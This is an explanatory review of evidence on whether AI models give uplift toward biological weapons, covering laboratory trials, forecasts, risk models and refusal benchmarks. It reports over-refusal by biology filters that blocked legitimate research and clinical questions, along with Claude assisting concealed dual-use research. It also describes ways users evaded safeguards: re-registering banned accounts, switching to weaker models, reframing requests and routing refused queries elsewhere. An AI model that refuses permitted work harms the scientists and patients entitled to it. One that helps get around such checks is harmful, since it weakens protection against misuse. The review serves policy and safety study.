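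In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the laboratory notebooks and chat transcripts. Many participants had requested several materials, of which only some were right, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and another 4 used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore as high as 41% (12/29), rather than the 21% (12/56) that the first analysis implied.

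The transcripts show that the models often gave incorrect advice at this point. If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 people with models (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the control group. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right materials may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But it shows how bad advice could have hidden a benefit from better advice.

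Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly written prompts better. They expect that a new trial could find greater uplift, which seems likely for this task.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on a lack of practical experience as protection. The reanalysis of the trial offers some support for this view, since more than half of the control group learned to keep cells alive with neither a teacher nor a model, a skill biologists traditionally learn from a mentor. However, very few people in either group mastered all three core tasks in eight weeks.

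A real attacker could spend much longer and ask other people for help, which the trial did not allow. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do.

### Smaller laboratory studies

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico had already tried a similar comparison with ten employees who had no laboratory experience. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which five of them were given the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five only the internet. The task was a common three-day procedure in which bacteria produce a harmless protein.

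On the first attempt, three people with the model and one without it completed all three days. If the model made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur by chance about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, the totals were four people with the model and three without it. Chemical analysis confirmed the right product for three people with the model and two without it. Experts helped participants who got stuck, so the results do not show what either group could have done without that help.

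The pilot was useful mainly for what the researchers observed. They had first tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, but volunteers found it distracting, and its instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model largely solved this problem, but its long answers slowed people down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that such studies should describe in detail how people use a model, and should not aim mainly for statistical significance. They argue that people differ too much and that large enough groups are too hard to assemble. They also recommend dividing the work into independent segments, so that someone who fails the first can still attempt the second. The transcripts from Active Site's trial support detailed observation, because they contained wrong advice that the success rates did not show. But without a large control group,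 researchers could easily mistake ordinary learning for uplift.

This problem affects some of the evidence from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that in late 2024 models first wrote laboratory procedures that were judged accurate, and that such procedures have since proved feasible in a laboratory. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* adds that non-experts were almost five times more likely with AI than with the internet alone to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus. AISI also found that novices with access to AI can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks.

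The fivefold gain is compatible with Active Site's result, because it concerns writing a procedure, whereas Active Site measured whether people could carry one out. The finding about novices is weaker evidence of uplift without knowing how many would have succeeded without AI. In Active Site's trial, 69% of the people with models succeeded at cell culture, but so did 55% of the control group.

### The cost and pace of trials

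Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, drew lessons from it in an essay for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million. By his estimates, the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million, so a laboratory trial is not unusually expensive for the field. But at the same cost per participant, a trial with 320 people in each group would cost about $8 million.

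Righetti thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, designing and piloting the tasks, obtaining ethical approval and recruiting participants. He hopes dedicated teams can work faster now that the basic design exists.

The pace of AI development is a harder problem to solve. A developer may have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new leading models came out during the trial. Participants received GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week, which left little time to learn how to use either. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the trial ended.

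Righetti therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from the release of any particular model. Each could test several models, and developers could use the results to check whether their quicker benchmarks predict what people can do. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers use large trials to find exactly where models help and then build benchmarks around those points.

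Under this schedule, a developer might release a model months before a trial reveals a danger. Righetti accepts the delay where misuse is unlikely in the meantime and the developer can still tighten its safeguards. The schedule would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot take those copies back. He also urges companies to build and refine safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since good ones may take months to develop.

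So far the trials have fallen far short of this pace. In September 2026 the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still relied on the 2025 trial for its evidence on beginners in the laboratory. No comparable trial with newer models seems to have appeared since, although Active Site has said it intends to repeat its study.

### Novices or experts?

One objection to these trials is that trained biologists will get dangerous help from a model well before novices do, because they ask better questions and notice wrong answers. Governments and developers that wait for novices to succeed may therefore see the danger too late, even if they run trials often. Two past cases give some support to this concern. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with advanced scientific training. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US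 Army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

The reply is that there are far more novices. Suppose that one person in a million, whatever their education, would attempt a mass killing with biology if they could. That would be 300 of the 300 million people without specialist training, but an average of only 0.2 of the 200,000 people with doctorates in biology. An expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed for the two groups to be equally dangerous. A model that gave novices even a small chance of success could therefore create a large new risk.

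But a ratio of 1,500 is less extreme than it sounds if a novice's chance of success is close to zero. An expert with a 1% chance would be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice with a chance of 1 in 150,000. The argument from numbers becomes strong only once models can give novices a realistic chance of success. Trials with novices could help detect that change, but trials with experts would be better for earlier warning. A large group also falls between novices and experts, such as people with a biology degree but little research experience.

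There is little evidence on skilled people working with AI in the laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project in which OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, used GPT-5 to try to improve a common procedure for copying DNA. In each round, the model proposed eight to ten variations, scientists carried them out, and the model used the results to propose more. After five rounds on one part of the procedure and one round on another, the best combination of changes produced 79 times as many correct copies as the original procedure from the same amount of DNA.

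Most of this gain came from a simple change in handling that increased the yield 36-fold. A more inventive change to the chemistry increased it a further 2.6-fold. The researchers repeated the final tests three times, which was sensible because many promising variations had done worse when retested. The work used a harmless system, and OpenAI does not expect the new chemistry to replace the standard method for most purposes.

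The project shows that a model can contribute useful new ideas when trained people do the practical work. It does not measure uplift, because no comparable scientists tried to improve the procedure without the model. Such scientists might have found the simple handling change themselves. In a related test, a robot carried out one of the improved procedures and got a similar relative gain. Machines could eventually supply some of the manual skill that novices lack, but this robot's yields were about a tenth of those human scientists achieved.

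*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) covers a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT in which scientists said they use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. This evidence is about everyday research and may not apply to a biologist who needs help with one unfamiliar step.

By mid-2026 nobody appeared to have published a laboratory trial that compared experts with and without a model. Righetti points out that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, and that success is harder to define when the aim is to create something new rather than follow an established method. Research closer to a real threat needs stricter oversight. Experts also differ widely in what they already know, so chance differences between two small groups could easily hide a model's effect.

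One way around the last problem is a crossover design, in which each expert does two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, and half of them start with the model. The researchers then compare each person with themselves, much as Zhang and colleagues did with some of their novices. To detect an effect of half a standard deviation with 80% power, an ordinary trial needs about 125 people, while a crossover trial needs about 20 if scores on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.7. The difficulty is finding two tasks that are equally hard but different enough that what an expert learns from a model on the first does not help with the second.

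## What the use of released models shows

In a trial, researchers choose the participants and set the task. Conversations with a released model are more realistic evidence, but the developer has to work out who the users are and what they want the answers for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic knew of no other private company that had published evidence of this kind.

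### Five cases of concealed research

The five users worked in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, so they, or the services they used to reach it, hid their locations. Anthropic did not name the countries or institutions.

The first case began in May 2026, when a filter that screens for dangerous biology blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more harmful. They appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. This combination worried Anthropic, which investigated and banned the accounts involved. The operator of the service behind the accounts regained access within days, and Claude later helped edit documents about the research.

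In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals, the subject of the H5N1 dispute of 2011. Filters on the stronger models block such work, so all the conversations were with two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged the help limited and mainly clerical, but Claude also helped design studies.

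In the third case, a user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application for research on poxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Claude supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. The filters did not intervene because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although Anthropic acknowledges that the findings would be just as useful to someone trying to strengthen one.

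The last two cases involved toxins. Both researchers described largely medical goals and worked within state-supported programmes. One told Claude to keep the identities of certain agents vague in progress reports. Anthropic designed the filters to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, so they let through most of the work of these researchers, who were studying new compounds.

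Anthropic writes of the scientists in all five cases, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, on the chikungunya project: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." The company said it banned the users in the two toxin cases because they had broken its rules on location.

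Anthropic reviewed 30 days of Claude use associated with institutions of states it considers adversarial. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Any scientist in those states has to conceal their location to use Claude at all, so doing so is weak evidence of bad intent.

Two specialists who read the report before its release drew stronger conclusions. Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, saw real-world support for the concern that bad actors were secretly using AI to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens. Both assumed a hostile purpose,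 which Anthropic said it could not establish. The physician Céline Gounder (2026) observed in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic acted voluntarily and that no law required it to block anyone.

### The same request from a vaccine team

A vaccine team and a weapons programme may need the same help. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples from medicine. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they are vaccinating against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on a component of snake venom that makes blood pressure drop sharply. A filter based only on the request may therefore be unable to distinguish legitimate work from harmful work.

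Biosecurity specialists can also ask who is paying for the work and where it will take place. They can ask whether the stated purpose requires the dangerous step, or whether a vaccine team would have chosen a safer experiment. A funding agency that reviews a proposal at least knows the applicant's name and institution, but an AI developer may have only some text and an account opened under false details.

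In the chikungunya case, the topic triggered the filter, but the military institute made Anthropic much more suspicious. The military connection does not prove misuse, because military laboratories also do defensive research.

Knowing a user's intentions may not be enough to tell whether their work is harmful either. Anthropic cites the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive science. Ken Alibek, a senior official who defected to the United States in 1992, described scientists who learned the real purpose of their work only after a promotion. Such a researcher could answer every question honestly and still be helping to make a weapon. Openly malicious requests, by contrast, often come from unsophisticated people.

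### Five thousand false alarms

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate filter flags mostly harmless ones. In an invented example, 10 of a million conversations are harmful, and a filter catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It finds about 10 harmful conversations (0.99 × 10) and raises about 5,000 false alarms (0.005 × 999,990), so about one flag in 500 is correct.

This filter already catches nearly every harmful conversation, so making it more sensitive would achieve almost nothing. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about 0.001% of harmless conversations, which is 500 times lower than its current rate.

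The average also doesn't show whose conversations are wrongly stopped. A developer could truthfully report that its filter makes a mistake in only one harmless conversation in 200, even if the filter stopped about a quarter of biologists' conversations. This would happen if 20,000 of the million conversations were about professional biology and nearly all the false alarms fell among them.

Context can make the flags more useful. Suppose that accounts that hide their country produce 8 of the 10 harmful conversations but only 200 of the 5,000 false alarms. If reviewers read only the flagged conversations from those accounts, one in 26 would be harmful. The reviewers would also miss the other two harmful conversations and treat 200 harmless ones as suspect because the users hid their country.

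### Legitimate biologists refused

Some evidence of false alarms is anecdotal. In a forum thread from May 2026, *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, one user wrote that Claude would discuss hantavirus in general but flagged the conversation as soon as the user asked about developing a vaccine. The posts are anonymous, so it is unclear whether the filter stopped anyone who worked in public health.

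Several research groups measured the problem in 2026. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. The test included 61 legitimate tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that resembled research but concealed a hazard. The combinations refused 7% to 74% of the legitimate tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused a larger share of the legitimate tasks than of the hazardous ones.

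The combinations that refused more of the hazardous tasks also refused more of the legitimate ones, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues think the filters were mostly reacting to wording. The legitimate tasks often contained words such as "pathogen", while the hazardous tasks were written to avoid obvious warning signs. This makes the comparison a hard test for filters, but a careful attacker would avoid those signs too.

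Most refusals came from filters that the developers run separately from the model. For example, OpenAI's filter stopped GPT-5.5 from attempting 40% of the legitimate tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%. Wintermute and colleagues then asked the models to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%. This small gain is preliminary, because the filters left few cases for the models to judge. In one set-up, GPT-5.5 itself also now rejected 20% of the legitimate tasks, possibly because telling a model to look for danger makes it flag more tasks of every kind.

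Wintermute and colleagues do not regard every refusal of a legitimate task as a mistake. A service open to the public may reasonably be stricter than one that serves only verified scientists.

A model's overall refusal rate is a poor guide to its judgement. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differ mainly in whether the protein is harmless, borderline or dual-use. On identical requests, the refusal rates of 19 models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. *RefusalBench* measures judgement as the share of dual-use requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses, so a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0.

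Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although it ranked only seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use requests. But the test sorts requests largely by the organism a protein comes from, and even the dual-use versions describe legitimate research. A model can therefore gain points by refusing a scientist who is working on a treatment.

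SecureBio proposes deciding who should receive each kind of information. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) sorted 542 requests written by specialists into three groups. Under their proposal, models would not answer the 249 requests related to catastrophic harm for any general user, would answer the 149 dual-use requests only for verified scientists, and would answer the remaining 144 for everyone.

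Models also often answer requests they should refuse. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a new model, Beam, a score of 64.6% on the 398 BioTIER requests that models should not answer for general users. That was the second-highest score among 13 models, so most of the others failed to refuse more than a third of the requests that SecureBio's specialists wanted them to refuse.

*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) reports that the developer's own safeguards refused about a third of legitimate biology questions for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but none for Gemini 3.5 or OpenAI's o4-mini. A customer building a product on either Claude model cannot undo those refusals by adding a better filter, because the request has already failed. Mahato also cautions that refusal rates do not show a reduction in biological risk. For instance, an answer with a warning may still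 contain the information that caused concern.

### Anthropic's change of course on Fable 5

Anthropic accepted a very high rate of false alarms when it launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026. Its filter blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic said the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while it refined the filter.

Anthropic then rewrote the filter's rules to allow more harmless uses, with advice from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the filter. In Anthropic's tests, the 7 August update reduced the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. A similar cut to the 5,000 false alarms in the invented example would leave 750 for the same 10 harmful conversations. Anthropic gave no matching figure for harmful requests, saying only that it had checked that the new filter would still generally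 block them.

The update mainly helped patients, students and clinicians. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Opus 5 is still useful for such work, as the poxvirus application shows. Anthropic increasingly relies on checking who professional users are. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives scientists access to several Claude models with more permissive safeguards. After the toxin cases, the company concluded that a filter alone could not both allow beneficial research and prevent harm.

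### What developers' records leave out

Anthropic chose its five cases because they were notable, so they are a poor basis for estimating how common misuse is. Five detected cases imply about ten in total if its methods detect half of all such projects, and about 100 if they detect one in 20. Nobody outside the company can tell which figure is closer, and the company may not know either. A user in a permitted country whose questions looked routine might not trigger a filter or break a location rule.

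The records also cannot show how much Claude's help mattered. Anthropic's staff estimated its value by reading the conversations, without the control group an uplift trial would have. The users were working scientists who could have written a grant application or analysed data without AI, though perhaps more slowly. An application drafted in an hour may save weeks of writing, but the experiments would still take as long.

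Refusals may simply send people to other models. In the chikungunya case, the service the researchers used passed along to another company's more permissive model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic could see this happening but could not tell from its own records how the other model responded.

Companies may have no records of how people use models that anyone can download and run. Weidener and colleagues also tested 15 requests with an explicitly harmful aim and no defensive or medical purpose, asking each model five times. Three downloadable models, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2, each refused only one of the 75 attempts. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, which is also downloadable, refused 67, so public weights do not always mean weak safeguards. But Weidener and colleagues reached all the models through online services, and people who run their own copy can do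 so without a provider's filters and monitoring.

Chatbot records also don't cover much of the specialised software biologists use. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026) argues that the most important AI tools for designing biological products are not chatbots. Kaelber, who studies how viruses jump between species and uses AI in bioengineering, thinks such tools already let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, although making the altered viruses still requires access to vital supplies. He therefore doubts that stronger safeguards on leading chatbots would do much to prevent biological threats.

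## From test results to estimates of risk and release decisions

Trials measure what people can do with a model, and developers' records show what some users ask it for. Neither gives the chance of a catastrophe, which a developer has to consider when deciding whether to release a model and with what protections. Specialists usually estimate that chance by treating an attack as a chain of steps. In its simplest form,

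expected deaths per year = attempts per year × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ × deaths per successful attack

Each *p* is the chance of completing one step after completing the earlier ones. Because a state laboratory and a lone amateur have very different chances, analysts do the calculation separately for each type of attacker and then add the results.

### Who reaches the end of the chain

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, used a chain of this kind to compare amateurs, disgruntled scientists and governments. They assumed that weak actors greatly outnumber powerful ones, and that an actor's chance of completing a step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve. They concluded that if someone released a pathogen, it would probably be a powerful actor, but that weak actors quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls.

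An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose that 10,000 amateurs each have a 10% chance of completing any step, and that 10 well-funded programmes each have a 90% chance. If they all try an attack with five steps, the expected number of successes is 0.1 for the amateurs (10,000 × 0.1⁵) and 5.9 for the programmes (10 × 0.9⁵). With three steps, it is 10 for the amateurs and 7.3 for the programmes, and with two steps, it is 100 and 8.1. An AI model that let everyone complete a step without difficulty would have the same effect as removing that step.

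Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one does the most to limit who succeeds. Montague (2023) reads their paper as an argument that amateurs and disgruntled individuals, taken together, already pose most of the danger, and stresses their caveat that one much harder step might overturn this conclusion. The old dispute over tacit knowledge matters here because a model that explains only the theory changes little if practical skill is by far the hardest step, whereas help with any step matters if practical skill is just one of several that are similarly hard.

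### Why fivefold skill need not mean fivefold risk

Suppose a trial found that novices were five times as likely to complete a step with a model as without one. If nothing else changed, a novice who attempted an attack would be five times as likely to succeed. The total risk would rise by less, because some of it comes from sources the model does not affect, such as state programmes, trained scientists and laboratory accidents. If novices accounted for a third of the original risk, the new total would be 2/3 + 5 × 1/3, or about 2.3 times the old one.

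Total risk can also rise by more than a test of one step suggests, because gains at several steps multiply and a model might persuade more people to try.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, quantified a chain of this sort for GovAI, a research non-profit. He considered only individuals and very small groups who make a virus to start an epidemic. His model has six quantities: the number of people of each type, what share could make a virus in a laboratory, what share the authorities would stop, what share would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would then die. He estimated these from past cases, interviews, comparisons with other fields and a forecasting survey.

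Righetti then supposed that AI enabled a further 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers produce satisfactory operational plans. He estimated that the number of people able to make such a virus would rise 11-fold, from about 89,000 to 981,000, but that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%. The chance rises less partly because he assumes that biologists with laboratory doctorates, many of whom need no help, are considerably more likely to try than the people AI would newly enable.

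Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion (roughly $8 million each), the amount OpenAI uses to define "severe harm". His estimates are very uncertain. The 90% range for the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.02% to 1.4% without AI assistance and 0.15% to 13% with it. The top of the range without AI is higher than the central estimate with it.

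Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the work and gave their own figures. Their median estimates were 0.1% without the assistance and 0.6% with it. This agreement is encouraging, but the reviewers had seen Righetti's analysis, so their estimates were not independent of his.

Experts have disagreed much more when they worked separately. Righetti cites two analysts of nuclear terrorism, Bunn and Mueller, who used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions. Even detailed analyses require judgement. Gryphon Scientific wrote the US government a 1,021-page analysis of dangerous virus research, and Undark reports that one of its calculations included how much air a typical duck inhales each minute. Analysts still have to decide which accident records are relevant and whose figures for a virus's lethality to believe.

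### What forecasters expected of the laboratory trial

Many of these quantities are matters of judgement, so it helps to know how accurate the judges are. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert and public predictions, had a rare chance to check. Before Active Site had the results of its 2025 trial with beginners in the laboratory, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many participants would complete all three core tasks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the median forecasts with the actual result.

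| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists were furthest off, mainly because they overestimated what beginners could do without a model. People who have done a procedure for years may forget how hard it was to learn. The virologists expected models to add 10 percentage points, and the superforecasters about 8.

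None of the differences between groups was statistically significant. The closest to significance was the difference between the virologists' forecasts and everyone else's for the group with models (p = 0.065). When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the three groups stayed in the same order more than 75% of the time, which leaves a fair chance that a new survey would rank them differently.

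The institute also asked the forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the results of the trial. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

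Forecasters then considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25% of participants succeeded with models and 5% without, a fivefold uplift. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7% in this scenario, and to 1.3% in one where half of the participants succeeded.

These answers fit the earlier arithmetic closely. If 0.2 percentage points of the risk do not depend on how well novices do, and each percentage point of success in the trial adds another 0.02, then success rates of 5%, 25% and 50% give risks of 0.3%, 0.7% and 1.2%. Forecasters were not asked to divide the risk this way, but doing so would make sense, because the institute's definition included accidental releases as well as attacks, and a better adviser for novices would do little to change the chance of an accident at an established laboratory.

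The second round of answers also fell within a much narrower range. This is only weak evidence of greater accuracy, because the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the results.

### Forecasts about scores and safeguards

The institute had already published another study of expert opinion in 2025, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants thought AI would not match such a team until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

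Forecasters underestimated how quickly test scores would rise and overestimated how much models would help in the laboratory. Both mistakes make sense if they thought a model that could pass the test would also be a good laboratory teacher.

The two surveys are also hard to reconcile. If the experts in the first survey had been right, o3's result should have raised the risk to about 1.5%. Yet the second survey, which began after that result, again produced a median of 0.3%. Different people took part, so the lower estimate may not mean that anyone changed their mind. People who imagine an AI system that beats top virologists may also picture much broader progress than the actual system brings.

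The median expert also put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, slightly lower than the 1.5% for a high score on a written test. Anyone who compared the two scenarios carefully should find the first at least as alarming. The forecasts are therefore better evidence that experts expect some increase than of its exact size.

In the scenario where half of non-experts could make the virus, two measures together would lower the experts' median risk estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the added risk. Leading models would have to be proprietary and hard to misuse, and companies that make DNA to order would have to screen customers and orders. The first measure would be hard to achieve because anyone can already download capable models.

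### Which threats to count

All these estimates depend on choosing the right attack to study, and Peppin and colleagues think that much of the field has not done so. They examined two ways AI might increase biological risk, by giving people information and by designing harmful organisms or toxins, and found the studies of both to be early, often speculative and sometimes opaque. Gryphon Scientific had helped with three of the four language model tests they listed, so the tests were not fully independent of one another. None of the tests that compared a model with the internet had shown a statistically significant increase in risk.

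Peppin and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biology. They wanted researchers to analyse the whole chain of steps that could lead to harm, including access to materials and laboratories, and to pay more attention to AI systems built specifically for biology.

Their criticism of the methods is better supported than their reassurance about the risk. Small trials that find no significant difference cannot rule out a large one, and those trials used AI models from early 2024 or earlier. Righetti's risk model covers the whole chain, as they recommended, but he had to rely on expert opinion for several links because nobody had measured them.

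Pannu and colleagues argue that asking whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning" is ambiguous and leaves out too much. They say evaluators should ask whether the model makes large-scale harm more likely, whatever the user's intention. That would include a well-meaning scientist who creates a dangerous virus by accident, and diseases that devastate crops or livestock. They start with pandemics because once one begins, there may be few chances to stop it.

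A simple calculation supports this priority. An attack with a 1% chance of killing 100 people causes one death on average, while one with a 0.01% chance of killing a million causes 100 deaths. But the result depends on the small probability, which is the hardest number to estimate. A test aimed at pandemics may also miss an AI model's ability to help with smaller, more likely attacks.

Evaluators have set this boundary at very different levels. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by researchers at Amazon and Nemesys Insights, sets a minimum of 100 casualties, compared with 100,000 deaths in the institute's surveys. Its trial confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. That finding is of little use for estimating the risk of a pandemic, which depends less on the number of casualties than on whether a disease spreads.

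Experts also disagree about which attackers to focus on. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes an article by Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on risk chains. They welcome AI companies' attention to pandemics but think the field is "overly focused" on the lone terrorist with a virus. States and terrorist groups receive much less study. Righetti acknowledges that his estimate covers the lone-terrorist case and says other threats need separate analysis.

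Lone attackers are convenient to study because experimenters can recruit students or other novices to play the part, whereas they cannot recruit a state weapons programme for an uplift trial. By Sandberg and Nelson's reasoning, though, powerful actors are more likely to cause a release as long as an attack has many difficult steps.

### When coding agents help both novices and experts

Biosecurity specialists used to divide the danger from AI into two parts. Language models would "raise the floor" by making existing knowledge available to novices, and specialised biological models would "raise the ceiling" by letting experts design worse pathogens. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue that this division is breaking down. Language models can now run the specialised tools, which helps novices use those tools and lets experts try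 far more designs.

Righetti and colleagues expect coding agents to go further by altering biological models or building new ones. In a small test they report, an AI engineer with no background in biology used a coding agent to partly undo a safety measure in a biological model. The test is weak evidence because it had no control group and one of the two measured changes was not statistically significant. They think the altered model adds little risk, since better ones are already public.

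Righetti and colleagues' wider argument depends on which step in building a harmful tool is hardest. They estimate that training AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million in computing, while the laboratory data it was trained on cost about $12 billion to collect. If a harmful tool would need new data on that scale, an agent that makes programming cheap removes only a minor obstacle. They think a lack of data may be a strong barrier but are unsure whether this holds for every problem in biology.

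They recommend that developers of powerful biological models check who their users are, and that developers of language models test whether those models can modify or build biological tools as well as run them. They want governments to require screening of DNA orders and to restrict access to the most dangerous data. Such controls do not depend on programming being difficult.

Including the ceiling can change an estimate considerably. In Righetti's 2025 model, AI that also helped attackers find new viruses would raise expected deaths from 14,000 to 50,000 a year.

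### The decision on Claude Opus 4

A developer cannot wait for specialists to settle these disputes before it releases a model. Capability thresholds are meant to help by setting in advance what protections a model needs at a given level of ability. Anthropic's policy in 2025 required stronger protections if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it.

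The second condition decided the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* states that the company had not established whether the model needed the stronger AI Safety Level 3 protections. It applied them anyway, "to err on the side of caution", and said it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed the model was below the threshold. It had expected to need them soon and had already begun preparing. Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time under the older, weaker standard.

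The new protections included filters that scan conversations as they happen and can block them, wider monitoring, and payments to outsiders who found weaknesses. Anthropic aimed them at extended help with making weapons rather than at every commonly available fact. This is consistent with the chain, in which one fact is rarely the hardest step. Anthropic admitted that the filters might sometimes block legitimate questions. The company also added more than 100 security measures, mainly to stop criminals and other groups from stealing the model. One limits how fast data can leave its systems, so anyone copying a model's enormous files would probably set off an alarm before finishing.

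Three weeks later, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the evidence behind such decisions in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They concluded that existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. Models had saturated most of the public benchmarks. Developers described many other tests so briefly that outsiders could not tell what they measured, and no developer had tested whether users could acquire the necessary equipment or manual skill.

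Ho and Berg singled out Anthropic's trial of attack planning. Its control group scored 25%, and one of the company's thresholds for significant additional risk was a fivefold gain, which would be a score of 125%. If scores could not exceed 100%, the largest possible gain was fourfold, and no model could have reached the threshold. The 2.53-fold gain Anthropic reported for Opus 4 would correspond to a score of about 63%. Anthropic had not published the scale, so they could not tell whether the threshold was impossible to reach or they had misunderstood it.

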